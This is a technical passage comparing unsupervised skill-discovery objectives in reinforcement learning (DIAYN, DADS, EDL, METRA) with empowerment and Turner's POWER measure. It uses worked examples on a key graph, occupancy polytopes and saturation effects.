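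On simulated robots, DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards, hop, flip and fall over. Without ever receiving the standard hopping task's reward, some skills for a one-legged hopper scored over 1,000 on that task, about the bottom of the range the paper gives for agents trained directly on the reward. Other hopper skills dived backwards or fell over immediately. By DIAYN's measure, a fall is a good skill if it looks different from every other fall, even if the robot can do nothing afterwards.

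**DADS**, from Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, makes the skill identifiable from the next state s′ given the current state s. The objective is I(S′; Z | S), and it splits the mutual information the other way round:

I(S′; Z | S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, Z).

The first term is large when the skills together produce varied next states, and the second is small when each skill's next state is predictable. DADS trains a model q(s′ | s, z) to predict the next state from the current state and skill, rather than a discriminator to infer the skill. The reward compares the probability this model gives the observed next state under the current skill with the average probability it gives that state under other skills drawn from p(z).

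A DADS skill is therefore a way of moving, whereas a DIAYN skill tends to be a region to occupy. For example, "head north" can be a single DADS skill anywhere on the map. DADS also favours predictable behaviour. Sharma and colleagues report that their simulated cheetah learned to run in both directions, but that the objective discourages flips because the landing is hard to predict. On a four-legged robot, the paths of DADS skills varied much less from run to run than those of DIAYN skills. Training also produces a predictive model of each skill, which a planner can use later.

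The DADS reward uses an average over other codes to approximate the unknown p(s′ | s). Sharma and colleagues show in an appendix that the error from any such approximation runs in the wrong direction for a lower bound. The DADS score is therefore not a strict lower bound, and a high score can overstate how much control the skills give.

Later work has mostly kept DIAYN's fixed distribution over skills, p(z). *IR-VIC* (2019) went back to using final states, as VIC did, but held p(z) fixed. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) notes that fixing it often works better. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) still uses a set of equally likely codes, a policy conditioned on the code, and the mutual information between the code and a future state. It replaces the discriminator with a learned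 model of each skill's discounted state occupancy, which can be trained on recorded data.

### Seven outcomes on the key graph

One can work out the best set of skills on the key graph exactly. Suppose the agent starts at J, can have any number of skills, and judges each skill by the state it leads to after two moves. The best score is then the two-step empowerment of J, 2.81 bits, which the agent achieves by ending equally often in each of the three dead ends and four rooms.

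Four of the seven outcomes lie behind the key, so an agent that samples its skills from this distribution goes to K with probability 4/7. An agent that picked its first move at random would go there only 1/4 of the time. To check the optimum, let x be the probability of going to K, and divide each branch evenly among its end states. The mutual information, which here is just the entropy of the final state, is then

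h(x) + x · log₂ 4 + (1 − x) · log₂ 3,

where h(x) is the entropy of the choice between the branches. Setting the derivative to zero gives x/(1 − x) = 4/3, so x = 4/7.

This number equals the optimality probability of moving to K calculated in the previous section, because both calculations give seven outcomes equal weight. The skill distribution weights them equally because that maximises entropy. In the reward calculation, the weights are equal because each of the seven places is equally likely to have the highest reward when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

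The match needs several conditions, and it is fairly easy to break:

- *Deterministic moves.* Suppose the key opened a random room, whichever room the agent chose. The agent could then control only which dead end it enters or whether it takes the key, and the best skill distribution would go to K with probability 1/4. The optimality probability would be about 0.16 with uniform rewards, since the average of four rewards has to beat the best of three.
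- *Inescapable outcomes, each behind a single first move.* In the lookout map from the previous section, the agent can leave the lookout and reach the valleys the long way round. A long run judged only by its final state could take either route to a valley, so the best distribution over final states doesn't determine how often the agent goes north.
- *Independent, identically distributed, continuous rewards.* If all four rooms always had the same reward as one another, K would be the best move only 1/4 of the time, but the skill distribution would still send 4/7 of runs there. Continuity rules out ties.
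- *A discount factor near 1.* An agent with a lower γ also cares about the reward at K itself, which it collects on the way.

The last condition can be illustrated numerically by replacing the two-move deadline with a random stopping time, so that the discount factor γ appears on both sides of the comparison. At γ = 0, only the next state matters. Turner and colleagues point out that an optimal agent then goes to the neighbouring state with the highest reward. This is equally likely to be any of the four, so moving to K has an optimality probability of 1/4. The best skill distribution also sends 1/4 of runs there. As γ approaches 1, both probabilities approach 4/7. They differ in between. At γ = 0.9, the best skill distribution goes to K with probability 0.54, and the optimality probability with uniform rewards is 0.51.

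So the agreement comes from counting outcomes in a symmetric environment. The agent goes to K in four of its seven skills because four of the places it can end up are on the other side, not because training it to be distinguishable gave it a preference for keys.

A fixed p(z) weakens even this. With seven equally likely codes, the best arrangement gives each outcome one code. With ten, the best arrangement gives three outcomes two codes each and the others one, for a score of 2.72 bits. The score is the same whichever outcomes get the extra codes, so anywhere from 40% to 70% of runs may pass through K.

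### Three skills, and no need for the key

If the agent has only three equally likely skills, the score can't exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which is the total uncertainty about which skill is running. Any three skills that end in distinct states reach this maximum, whether they end in D1, D2 and D3 or pick up the key and end in R1, R2 and R3. There are 35 such sets of end states, and they all get the same score from a discriminator that sees the state after two moves, so the objective gives the agent no reason to take the key.

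The other two ways of judging a skill don't help:

| Three skills ending in | State after two moves | Every visited state, average over two moves | Next state given current state, total over two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| three dead ends | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| two dead ends and a room | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| three rooms | 1.58 bits | 0.79 bits | 1.58 bits |

DIAYN scores every visited state, which puts the three rooms at a disadvantage (leaving aside its bonus for random actions). All three skills pass through K on the first move, where the discriminator can only guess, so they earn nothing there. If only one skill uses the key, it loses no reward, because K then identifies it. Over a longer run the penalty shrinks, since the agent spends only one step at K, but the three rooms never gain an advantage. The DADS objective gives the same total for all three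 sets. The agent reveals which skill it is running on the first move with three dead ends and on the second with three rooms.

Although all but one of the 35 sets use the key at least once, a trained agent may not learn to use it, because training doesn't pick a set at random. An untrained agent moving at random ends up in any given dead end a quarter of the time and in any given room only a sixteenth of the time. It sees the dead ends first, and if the three skills settle there, the score is already at its maximum.

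This matters mainly if the agent goes on learning. An agent that knows three rooms is one unfamiliar action away from the fourth, while an agent that knows three dead ends may never have held the key. For a single task with independent, identically distributed rewards, it makes almost no difference to a patient agent, which gets the best of three draws either way and averages 3/4.

With four skills, at least one has to go through K, because there are not enough dead ends for all four. Each doubling of the number of skills also raises the ceiling by one bit. But adding skills is not enough in a realistic environment, because a discriminator can tell apart so many states that any practical number of skills will fit into a small fraction of them.

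### Saturation

The general problem is that the score saturates once the discriminator can identify every skill with near certainty. The score is then close to its maximum of log₂ N bits for N skills, so the agent gains almost nothing by making the skills more different.

Suppose two skills take a robot to two points on a floor, and its stopping position has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre along the line between them. An observer guesses the skill from which point the robot is nearer to. If the points are 6 millimetres apart, the guess is wrong about once in 740 runs, and the final position gives at least 0.985 bits of information about the skill. If they are 6 metres apart, the position gives 1 bit. Moving the points a thousand times further apart therefore adds at most 0.015 bits, which could easily be too small a gain for a learning algorithm to detect.

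Mutual information does not take distance into account, so this behaviour is correct under the objective. But the discriminator may distinguish between states that nobody would call different outcomes. In the DIAYN experiments, for example, the state of the simulated four-legged robot has 111 dimensions. Two skills could leave the robot standing in the same spot with one knee bent at slightly different angles, and the discriminator could still tell them apart.

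Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this and added a bonus for random actions to address it. A skill that has to act somewhat randomly and still be identifiable must keep away from other skills, or its randomness will carry it into the states they visit. In a test with a point moving in a box, raising the weight on randomness made the skills visit more varied states, until the weight was so high that the skills became hard for the discriminator to distinguish. But the bonus pushes skills apart only as far as the noise spreads them, so it raises the ceiling slightly without removing it.

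Designers can also restrict the discriminator's input. If it receives only the robot's position on the floor, a bent knee no longer helps distinguish one skill from another. Eysenbach and colleagues used this restriction to improve navigation with the four-legged robot, and Sharma and colleagues needed it to get competitive navigation skills from DIAYN for their comparison. The restriction works, but it means the designer chooses which differences matter, and unsupervised discovery was supposed to do much of that work.

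Once an agent's skills are distinguishable and its reward has saturated, it loses reward by exploring. Campos and colleagues calculated the reward for an agent with N skills and perfect estimates of where each one goes. The agent can earn up to log N in familiar states. In a state that no skill has ever visited, the discriminator has no data, and if it assigns every skill equal probability, the reward is zero. Gregor and colleagues had already noticed this problem in VIC.

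Campos and colleagues trained ten skills in a maze of rooms joined by narrow openings. They used simplified versions of two existing methods, one that predicts the skill from the state and one that predicts the state from the skill. With both, most of the skills went to different parts of the first room, and together they covered no more of the maze than an untrained policy did. The objectives that reward distance or coverage are attempts to make the agent travel farther.

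## What the optimal skill set looks like and whether it serves many goals

Suppose the discriminator is exact, the policy can represent any behaviour, and the agent finds the skill set with the highest possible mutual information. It still isn't obvious which skills the agent would have, or whether they would help with a later task. Both questions become easier if we treat each policy as a point in space.

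### Policies as points

The discounted state occupancy of a policy is a list of numbers, one per state, that add up to 1. In an environment with three states, an occupancy such as (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for spending all the time in one state. Each additional state adds a dimension. The environment's dynamics rule out much of this space. On the key graph, for example, an agent that starts at J can never have an occupancy above 1 − γ at K, because it leaves K after one step.

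*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) describes the shape of the set of achievable occupancies. If an agent can produce two occupancies, it can also produce any weighted average of them by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose which policy to follow. (An ordinary policy that randomizes its actions in the right proportions in each state gives the same result.) The achievable set therefore has no dents. It is a polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners, and every corner is the occupancy of some deterministic policy.

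Starting from J in the key graph, the set of possible state occupancies has seven corners. Three put all the occupancy on a dead end. The other four put 1 − γ on K and γ on a room, so at γ = 0.9 the route to R3 has 0.1 on K and 0.9 on R3. Every other policy from J has an occupancy that is a weighted average of these seven.

For a reward function that depends only on the state, a policy's expected reward is the sum of each state's reward times that state's share of the occupancy. This sum changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the polytope, so its maximum always occurs at a corner, though other points may tie. Conversely, every corner is the single best point for some reward function. An agent with one skill for each corner could therefore achieve the highest expected reward for any state-only reward function by picking the right skill.

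The power-seeking theorems in the second section counted only behaviours that are strictly best for some reward function. Turner and colleagues call these non-dominated visit distributions. At a given discount factor, they are the corners of the polytope for the agent's current state, apart from a difference in scale. One of their examples had two neighbouring states and an agent that could stay in either. Shuttling between the two then has the same occupancy as moving next door for good with some probability (0.53 at γ = 0.9) and staying put otherwise, so it is never the single best choice. If the agent can't stay next door, shuttling becomes a corner.

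Turner and colleagues prove that the non-dominated distributions are enough to compute the optimal value of every reward function. They also prove that each one is strictly best with positive probability if the reward distribution covers some range of values at every state independently. For such reward distributions, POWER depends only on the non-dominated distributions, and on all of them.

### The best skills sit at corners

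Mutual information has a simple meaning in this picture. It is the average distance of the skills from their own average, where "distance" means KL divergence:

I(Z; S) = E[ KL( p(s | z) ‖ p(s) ) ].

Suppose one skill on the key graph goes to D1 half the time and to D2 the other half. If we replace it with two skills, one for each dead end, and give each half of the old skill's probability, the average occupancy doesn't change. But the new skills are farther from that average than the old one was, so the score rises. The same replacement works for any skill that blends others. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that every skill in an optimal set sits at a corner and is therefore optimal for some reward function. Bastankhah and colleagues say the objective favors "extreme" ways of affecting the future.

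The result is somewhat reassuring because the objective uses no reward, yet every behaviour it selects is optimal for at least one reward function. But the guarantee is weak, since even a hopper that dives to the floor is optimal for a reward function that rewards lying in that spot.

The optimum also determines how often the agent uses each skill. Raising a skill's probability moves the average closer to it. At the optimum, all the skills in use are equally far from the average, and no achievable policy is farther away. On the key graph at γ = 0.9, each dead-end skill has a probability of 0.154 and each room skill has a probability of 0.134. All seven are 2.70 bits from the average, and this distance is the potential empowerment of J.

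### Fewer skills than goals

This equal-distance property limits the number of skills. In an environment with |S| states, the average occupancy has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill in use adds an equation, because its distance from the average must equal the common distance. With more than |S| skills, there would be more equations than unknowns, and a solution would exist only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues rule out such coincidences with a regularity condition and conclude that an optimal set has at most |S| distinct skills. In one of their three-state examples, the optimal set has only two.

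By this argument, a very large or continuous set of codes doesn't give the agent unlimited skills, as designers sometimes hope, because the surplus codes end up as duplicates. Ji and colleagues still give a good reason to use a continuous code. The agent can always reproduce the best skill probabilities by assigning more of the code space to some skills than to others, which is often impossible with a finite number of equally likely codes. On the key graph, each dead end would get 15.4% of the code space and each room 13.4%.

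There can be far more corners than states, up to |A| to the power |S|, where |A| is the number of actions. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, that limit is about 3 × 10¹⁷. An optimal skill set will therefore usually omit many policies that are needed to maximize some reward function.

A corridor with ten stages illustrates the gap. At each stage the agent chooses to enter a left-hand or a right-hand state, and after the tenth it stays where it is. There are 1,024 routes, and each is optimal for some reward function. But a single state observed at a random time reveals only one of the agent's ten choices, so mutual information can't exceed 1 bit. Two skills, always-left and always-right, already achieve that. If there are rewards on the left at stage 3 and on the right at stage 7, an agent with only these two skills can't collect both.

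With only two stages, this is the second section's example of black and red states, where having two routes instead of four lowered POWER from about 0.67 to 0.62. The corridor is so symmetric that a set with every route would also score 1 bit, so leaving routes out neither raises nor lowers the score. In less symmetric environments, the optimal set must exclude some corners.

Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the best skill from such a set will be suboptimal for many reward functions. They define the "vertex discovery problem" as finding the smallest set of policies that covers every corner, and say they know of no tractable algorithm that solves it exactly. They also show that two natural fixes fail. Letting the discriminator see actions as well as states allows more skills, but in a three-state example the skills still covered only three of the six corners. Training one policy for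 each state–action pair, rewarded only for that pair, misses every policy that is optimal for a reward spread over two states.

### The average skill as a starting point

The same paper has a more positive result about the average of the skills. Suppose an agent starts from some occupancy ρ, an adversary chooses a reward function r, and the agent then adapts to a new occupancy ρ*. The agent pays for the reward it still misses and for the distance it has moved:

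cost = (best achievable reward) − E[ r under ρ* ] + KL( ρ* ‖ ρ ).

The agent chooses ρ* to minimize this cost. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the starting point with the lowest worst-case cost is the average occupancy of the optimal skills, and that its worst-case cost equals the maximum mutual information.

The agent can always move all the way to the optimal policy. It then misses no reward, and its only penalty is the KL divergence between that policy and the starting point ρ, so the penalty never exceeds the distance to the farthest achievable policy. The adversary can force a penalty equal to that distance by setting each state's reward to the logarithm of its share under the farthest policy divided by its share under ρ. With that reward, stopping short doesn't reduce the total penalty. The best starting point is therefore the one closest to its farthest policy, much as a planner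 might site a fire station to minimize the longest drive. Maximizing mutual information pushes the skills apart and places their average at exactly this point.

To use this starting point, the agent draws a skill at random and runs it. On the key graph at γ = 0.9, it would head for the key 54% of the time, and adapting to any reward function would take at most 2.70 bits.

The weak point is the model of adaptation, which corresponds to one exact step of a natural-gradient method that works directly on occupancies. A real agent changes the parameters of a policy and has to explore to find out how those changes affect where it goes. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model amounts to a very strong hypothetical learning algorithm. The penalty for reaching a room depends on how rarely the starting policy visits it, not on how hard it is to learn the way there. The guarantee also applies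 to the average of the skills under the worst possible reward, so it doesn't cover the common practice of keeping the skills separate and fine-tuning the best one.

### Potential empowerment as a radius

So far the agent's starting state has been fixed. *The Geometry of Empowerment* applies the same geometry to each state separately. Write P(s₀) for the polytope of occupancies that the agent can produce from s₀. Ji and colleagues prove that

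E_pot(s₀) = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of KL( p ‖ q ).

Potential empowerment is the information radius of the polytope of achievable occupancies. This radius is the distance between a distribution q and the achievable occupancy farthest from it, with q chosen to make that distance as small as possible. The best q is unique and is the average occupancy of an optimal skill set. A version of the theorem also holds in continuous environments, although the radius there can be infinite.

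On the key graph, the polytope for J has seven corners and the polytope for K has four, one for each room. The polytope for a dead end is a single point, so its radius is zero. Potential empowerment is the polytope's radius in KL divergence, and POWER is how far the same polytope extends in the direction of the reward, averaged over reward functions.

The corners can also be used to compute potential empowerment. Listing them all is usually impractical, so Ji and colleagues drew 500 random reward functions for each starting state of a five-by-five grid and solved for the best occupancy under each. Each solution is a corner. They then used a standard algorithm to find the best probabilities for those corners. The result is a lower bound, because random rewards can miss corners. Potential empowerment was highest in the middle of the grid. In the version with a hallway and a key, a policy trained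 to seek potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room.

Ji and colleagues describe such states as central, but the centre in the theorem is a probability distribution over future states, not a place the agent could go. The theorem shows that a state with high potential empowerment has a wide set of achievable futures. In an open room, that state also tends to be in the middle.

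### A hypothesis about many goals

In *Empowerment – an Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) proposed the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that empowerment supplies a motivation that doesn't depend on any task, and that the behaviour it produces is useful for a range of goals. Their evidence was a collection of cases, such as balancing a pole and finding well-connected places in a maze, and they said it wasn't conclusive. They also pointed out that if someone wants the agent to reach a state that isn't highly empowered, an agent that maximizes empowerment won't go there.

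That exception covers every task that requires the agent to settle somewhere on the key graph, because every place it can settle has zero empowerment. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about preparation. On this reading, an agent without a task moves to a state with many options, and once it learns the task, it stops seeking empowerment and uses one of them. Ji and colleagues prove a theorem about the second stage.

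In their setting, the agent is at s₀ with a fixed set of skills. Someone draws a reward function at random, and the agent runs the skill with the highest expected reward. The reward at each state is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution over states. If b is uniform, the variance is the same everywhere and equals the number of states. This is the "isotropic" prior, which favours no state over another. (The scaling by 1/b ensures that splitting a state into two identical halves doesn't change the distribution of returns.) Writing S₊ for the state at the random stopping time, the theorem says that

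E[ reward of the best skill ] ≥ I(Z; S₊) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where the mutual information is in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Each bit of effective empowerment therefore guarantees an expected reward of about 0.34. Any single fixed policy would average zero under this prior, so the whole amount comes from having a choice of skills.

The proof has two steps. First, the best skill does at least as well as the better of any one skill and the average of all the skills. The difference in reward between those two is Gaussian, and its typical size is proportional to the distance between their occupancies, so skills that are far from their average guarantee a gain. Second, mutual information can be large only if the skills are, on the whole, far from their average.

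This theorem only requires the agent to identify the best of the skills it already has, whereas the result about the average skill assumes an idealized learner. If the skill set includes every corner, the left-hand side is POWER for Gaussian rewards, up to a factor of γ, so potential empowerment gives a lower bound on that version of POWER.

The guaranteed reward can be far below the expected reward. If we ignore time spent in the starting state, an agent that can reliably reach either of two outcomes has an expected reward of 0.80, but the bound guarantees only 0.34. With 100 reliable outcomes, the expected reward is about 25 and the guarantee is 2.3. Ji and colleagues likewise found that the bound was most informative when the agent had strong control over a few outcomes.

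They call the theorem a partial answer to the hypothesis, which seems right. It shows that control over future states always has some value in a finite environment with isotropic rewards. The hypothesis also requires that more empowerment lead to better performance, since otherwise an agent gains nothing by seeking it. A lower bound can't establish that claim, which is false in general.

### When the state with fewer bits is better

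Compare two states from which the agent moves to an outcome and stays there for good. From state A, it can choose between two outcomes and always gets the one it chooses. From state B, it can aim at any of three outcomes, hitting its target with probability 0.85 and ending up in each of the other two with probability 0.075. Let rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with γ close to 1.

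State A has 1 bit of empowerment and a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. For state B, the best the agent can do is aim at the three outcomes equally often, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 minus the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the target is known:

1.585 − [ 0.85 · log₂(1/0.85) + 0.15 · log₂(1/0.075) ] = 1.585 − 0.760 = 0.83 bits.

Its POWER is about 0.694. Aiming at an outcome earns 0.075 of the reward at each of the three outcomes, plus an extra 0.775 of the reward at the target. The three rewards add up to 1.5 on average, and the largest averages 0.75, so the total is 0.075 × 1.5 + 0.775 × 0.75.

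| Starting state | Chance of hitting the target | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, two outcomes | 100% | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| B, three outcomes | 85% | 0.83 bits | 0.694 |
| three outcomes, less reliable | 76.7% | 0.57 bits | 0.6625 |

State A has more empowerment, but state B has more POWER. An agent that seeks empowerment would wait for its task at A and do worse on average than if it waited at B. The two measures disagree whenever the chance of hitting the target from B is between about 78% and 90%, so the example doesn't depend on one exact value.

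POWER and empowerment give different results because misses affect them differently. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy, so a 15% chance of missing reduces it moderately, and even a miss earns some reward. Perfect aim at B would raise POWER from 0.5, its value for an agent with no control, to 0.75, and the misses remove less than a quarter of that gain. But they remove almost half of the 1.585 bits of empowerment that perfect aim would give, because an observer who sees the outcome can no longer be sure which one the agent was aiming at.

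Ji and colleagues illustrate the same point by comparing a state with two outcomes to one with three. The three-outcome state hits its target with probability 23/30, as in the last row of the table, and they report that it has lower empowerment but higher expected reward. That ranking depends on how they scale the rewards. They set the variance equal to the number of outcomes, which makes rewards in the three-outcome environment typically about 22% larger. The best skill then earns about 0.95 with three outcomes and 0.80 with two. If every outcome had a reward variance of 1, it would earn 0.55 and 0.56, and the reversal would disappear. The reversal also disappears with uniform rewards on a common scale, where the best skill earns 0.6625 with three outcomes and 0.667 with two. Their general point still holds, because raising the hit rate to 85% produces a reversal without any difference in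 scale.

### Rewards that vary smoothly

In continuous worlds, an agent can have high empowerment but almost no influence over its reward. Ji and colleagues construct an environment where each of K skills jumps straight to its own point inside a ball of radius ε. The final state identifies the skill perfectly unless the random stopping time falls before the jump, so potential empowerment is γ · log₂ K bits however small the ball is. But for any reward function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the expected rewards of two skills can differ by at most 2γε.

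An agent can have high empowerment even when its choice of skill barely affects its reward. Suppose it has a million skills, each leading to a different point in a ball 1 millimetre in radius, and γ = 0.9. Its empowerment is 17.9 bits, but if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, its choice of skill changes the discounted reward by at most 0.0018. That limit stays the same if the agent can reach infinitely many points in the ball, though its empowerment is then infinite. Two skills that lead to buildings 100 metres apart give only 0.9 bits, but the choice between them could change the discounted reward by as much as 90.

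This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which assumes that the reward at each state is independent of the rewards next to it. If a designer divides a table top into a million cells, that assumption means a cup could earn a large reward in one cell and none in the next. For most real goals, the reward changes gradually with position, so a fine enough grid has the same problem as a continuous space. Adding noise, as Jung and colleagues did, keeps empowerment finite, but the amount of noise then determines how finely the measure divides the table.

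### Rewards that ignore what the agent controls

The isotropic prior also assumes that rewards vary equally in every direction, so any difference between two occupancies could matter for some task. If rewards vary less in some directions, the lower bound shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation in the direction where they vary least, and it is zero if they don't vary at all in that direction. Ji and colleagues show that the agent's actual gain can also be zero. For any number of skills K, they find an environment with γ · log₂ K bits of empowerment and a reward prior under which the choice of skill never makes a difference.

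The key graph gives a simple example of this. Suppose the four rooms always have equal rewards. An agent with the key can still choose among four rooms, so K still has 2 bits of empowerment. But the choice no longer affects the agent's reward, so the POWER of K falls from 4/5 to 1/2, the same as that of a dead end.

The problem is more serious when an agent must choose between kinds of control. It has 10 bits of empowerment beside a panel of ten working light switches, because it can produce 1,024 distinguishable patterns if it has time to set them all, but only 1 bit beside a door that it can open or close. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore wait by the switches and learn skills for controlling the lights, even if people care only about the door.

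POWER can represent this situation because it takes a reward distribution as an input, which empowerment does not. To make empowerment reflect which differences matter, one has to change the state description, for example by leaving out the lights, or replace mutual information with an objective that also measures how far apart the outcomes are.

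## Objectives based on distance, coverage and bottlenecks

Mutual information ignores how far apart outcomes are, so agents trained to maximize it tend to stay near their starting point, as in the maze experiment by Campos and colleagues. Researchers have since tried objectives that reward an agent for travelling far, visiting many different states, or reaching the junctions between regions. These objectives get agents to places that mutual-information training misses, but getting there does not necessarily let an agent do more.

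### Exploring first and choosing skills afterwards

Campos and colleagues don't blame the mutual-information objective itself. They blame the way existing methods estimate it, which is from the states the agent currently visits. An untrained agent visits few states, so training strengthens whatever differences it finds among those few. Their method, Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), keeps the objective but fixes the set of states in advance. It has three stages:

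1. *Exploration.* Collect a sample of the states that the skills should cover, ideally spread evenly over everything the agent can reach. The sample can come from a separate exploration policy, from recordings of people playing, or from an oracle that returns random valid states.
2. *Skill discovery.* Train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to sort the sampled states into as many groups as there will be skills. Each group gets a code z, and the network supplies a distribution q(s | z) over the states in the group. No policy exists yet.
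3. *Skill learning.* Train the policy π(a | s, z) with the reward log q(s | z), which is highest at the centre of the group that belongs to z.

The reward in the third stage never changes, so the agent no longer loses reward by leaving familiar states. Campos and colleagues tested EDL in two-dimensional mazes where the agent sees its own position but not the walls. In a small square maze, the older methods never reached the right-hand side, while EDL's skills spread over the whole maze. In a corridor twelve units long, the agent could reach the same places whether it started at the centre or the left end. EDL learned nearly the same skills from both starting points, but the older methods learned completely different ones.

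The exploration policy failed in the maze with narrow openings, so Campos and colleagues used an oracle for the first stage. The experiment supports the second and third stages but leaves exploration unsolved. In the third stage, the distribution q(s | z) was a Gaussian, which ignores walls, so an agent could earn a high reward by pressing against the wall nearest its target. A training technique for escaping such traps was crucial. Campos and colleagues suggest looking for a description of the state in which distance reflects how far an agent must travel between two states.

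### Distance measured in steps

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, build an objective on such a description. Temporal distance, in their definition, is the smallest number of steps that the agent needs to get from one state to another. Their method learns a function φ that turns each state into a point in a space with a few dimensions. Each skill code z is a direction in that space, and the agent should move as far as it can in that direction:

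maximize E[ (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z ], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all adjacent states s and s′.

Here s₀ and s_T are the first and last states of a run, and two states are adjacent if the agent can get from one to the other in one step. The constraint keeps φ from making distances arbitrarily large, because the outputs of φ for two states that are n steps apart can be at most n units apart.

The objective splits into a reward for each step,

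r(s, z, s′) = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

When these rewards are summed over a run, the intermediate positions cancel, leaving only the overall displacement. If z points east and a step moves φ by 0.8 units east and 0.6 units north, the agent earns 0.8. Training cycles through running skills, adjusting φ so the observed steps align better with their codes, and improving the policy with standard reinforcement learning.

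Mutual information measures the dependence between skills and states as the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(s, z) and the product p(s)p(z). Park and colleagues derive their objective by replacing the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The simple formula above follows from this after further restrictions, including one that limits skills to straight lines in the space of φ.

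This addresses the saturation problem from the third section, where increasing the distance between two skills' stopping points from 6 millimetres to 6 metres barely raised the mutual information. If the robot covers 6 centimetres in a step, 6 metres takes 100 steps and 6 millimetres takes at most one, so the limit on the METRA score rises a hundredfold. The same reasoning explains why φ tends not to encode bent knees. A leg can move through its full range in a few steps, but crossing the floor takes hundreds, so the score is higher when φ's few dimensions encode the robot's location.

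An earlier method, Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery (LSD), used the same kind of objective with Euclidean distance between state vectors. That works when the state is a list of positions and joint angles, but fails with camera images, where a change in lighting can alter every pixel while the robot stands still. Temporal distance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the state is recorded.

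Park and colleagues compared METRA with eleven earlier methods on five simulated robots and scenes. Only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid in different directions using camera images alone, with the floor coloured so that the images revealed the robot's location. Methods that try to visit every state failed to cover the floor even with a simpler four-legged robot whose joint angles they could read directly, because they could always find new leg positions to try. METRA's skills were also the best or nearly the best building blocks for later tasks. However, most of those tasks involved reaching places, and coverage for the moving robots was measured mainly by floor position, so the benchmarks suit an objective that favours travelling far.

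### What distance rewards on the key graph

With J at the origin, each dead end can be at most 1 unit away and each room at most 2. A room is exactly 2 units away only if K is 1 unit from J and the room is 1 unit beyond K in the same direction. All four rooms can therefore be 2 units away only if they are at the same point, in which case no code can distinguish them.

With two dimensions and codes spread evenly around a circle, the score is the perimeter of the polygon enclosing the final states, divided by 2π. If the four rooms share a point, the score is at most 1.17. The best compromise spreads them out, with two 1.96 units from J and two 1.64 units away, which raises the score to 1.28. In this arrangement, about 51% of the codes lead through K, compared with 57% at the mutual-information optimum for final states.

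An agent with only three skills has no reason to pick up the key if it maximizes mutual information, but it does if it maximizes a distance-based objective. The table shows the best METRA score after two moves for three codes that point in directions 120 degrees apart. The last column uses a looser constraint, explained in the next subsection.

| Three skills ending in | Every move at most 1 unit | Average squared move at most 1 |
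|---|---|---|
| three dead ends | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| two dead ends and a room | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| a dead end and two rooms | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| three rooms | 1.00 | 1.41 |

A mixed set scores highest because a dead end and a room are three moves apart, while two dead ends or two rooms are only two moves apart. An agent trained this way would learn to use the key, but it would do so because the rooms are far away. If K opened one room instead of four, the set with two dead ends and a room would still score 1.33. If one of the dead ends lay at the end of a ten-step corridor, it could be 10 units from J, and going there would earn five times the reward of going to any room.

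Distance also doesn't measure whether a move can be undone. Park and colleagues acknowledge that distance in φ is the same in both directions, although it may take one step to fall into a pit and a hundred to climb out. The constraint limits the distance between two states to the number of steps in the shorter direction. Walking through a door that locks behind the agent therefore counts as one step, the same as walking through one that stays open, although this difference is the important one for POWER.

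### METRA as a mutual-information method

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's success doesn't require abandoning mutual information skill learning (MISL). They first observe that METRA's constraint is stated for every pair of adjacent states, but the training code uses a single penalty weight for all pairs, so it constrains only the average squared length of a step. After long training on a four-legged robot, that average was 0.988, close to the limit of 1, while individual steps varied widely.

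On the key graph, the looser constraint reduces the incentive to use the key. An agent waiting in a dead end doesn't move in φ, which leaves more of the allowance for its other move. The best mixed set then beats three dead ends by 15% instead of 33%.

The main argument compares METRA with contrastive learning, which trains a model to match each item with its true partner and not with random ones. Applied to skills, it gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a code and a transition:

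I(S, S′; Z) ≥ E[ Δφ · z ] − E[ log E_z′ exp(Δφ · z′) ], with Δφ = φ(s′) − φ(s).

The first term is large when steps line up with the code that produced them. The second penalises steps that line up with randomly drawn codes z′. If the codes are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the penalty depends only on the length of the step, and for short steps it is approximately ‖Δφ‖²/(2d). METRA also penalises squared length, so it approximately maximises this bound when learning φ. In two dimensions the predicted coefficient is 0.25, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.23. When they replaced METRA's training objective for φ with the contrastive one, the robot covered just as much ground.

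METRA's policy reward, however, contains only the first term. In two dimensions, a perfectly aligned step of length 2 earns 2 without the penalty and about 1.2 with it, while a step of length 4 earns 4 without it and about 1.6 with it. The penalty therefore brings back a milder form of saturation. Zheng and colleagues describe METRA's policy objective as mutual information plus an exploration term, and when they restored the penalty in their own method, it failed to discover skills. So mutual information explains how METRA learns its description of the state, but the agent travels far partly because its reward omits the bound's penalty term.

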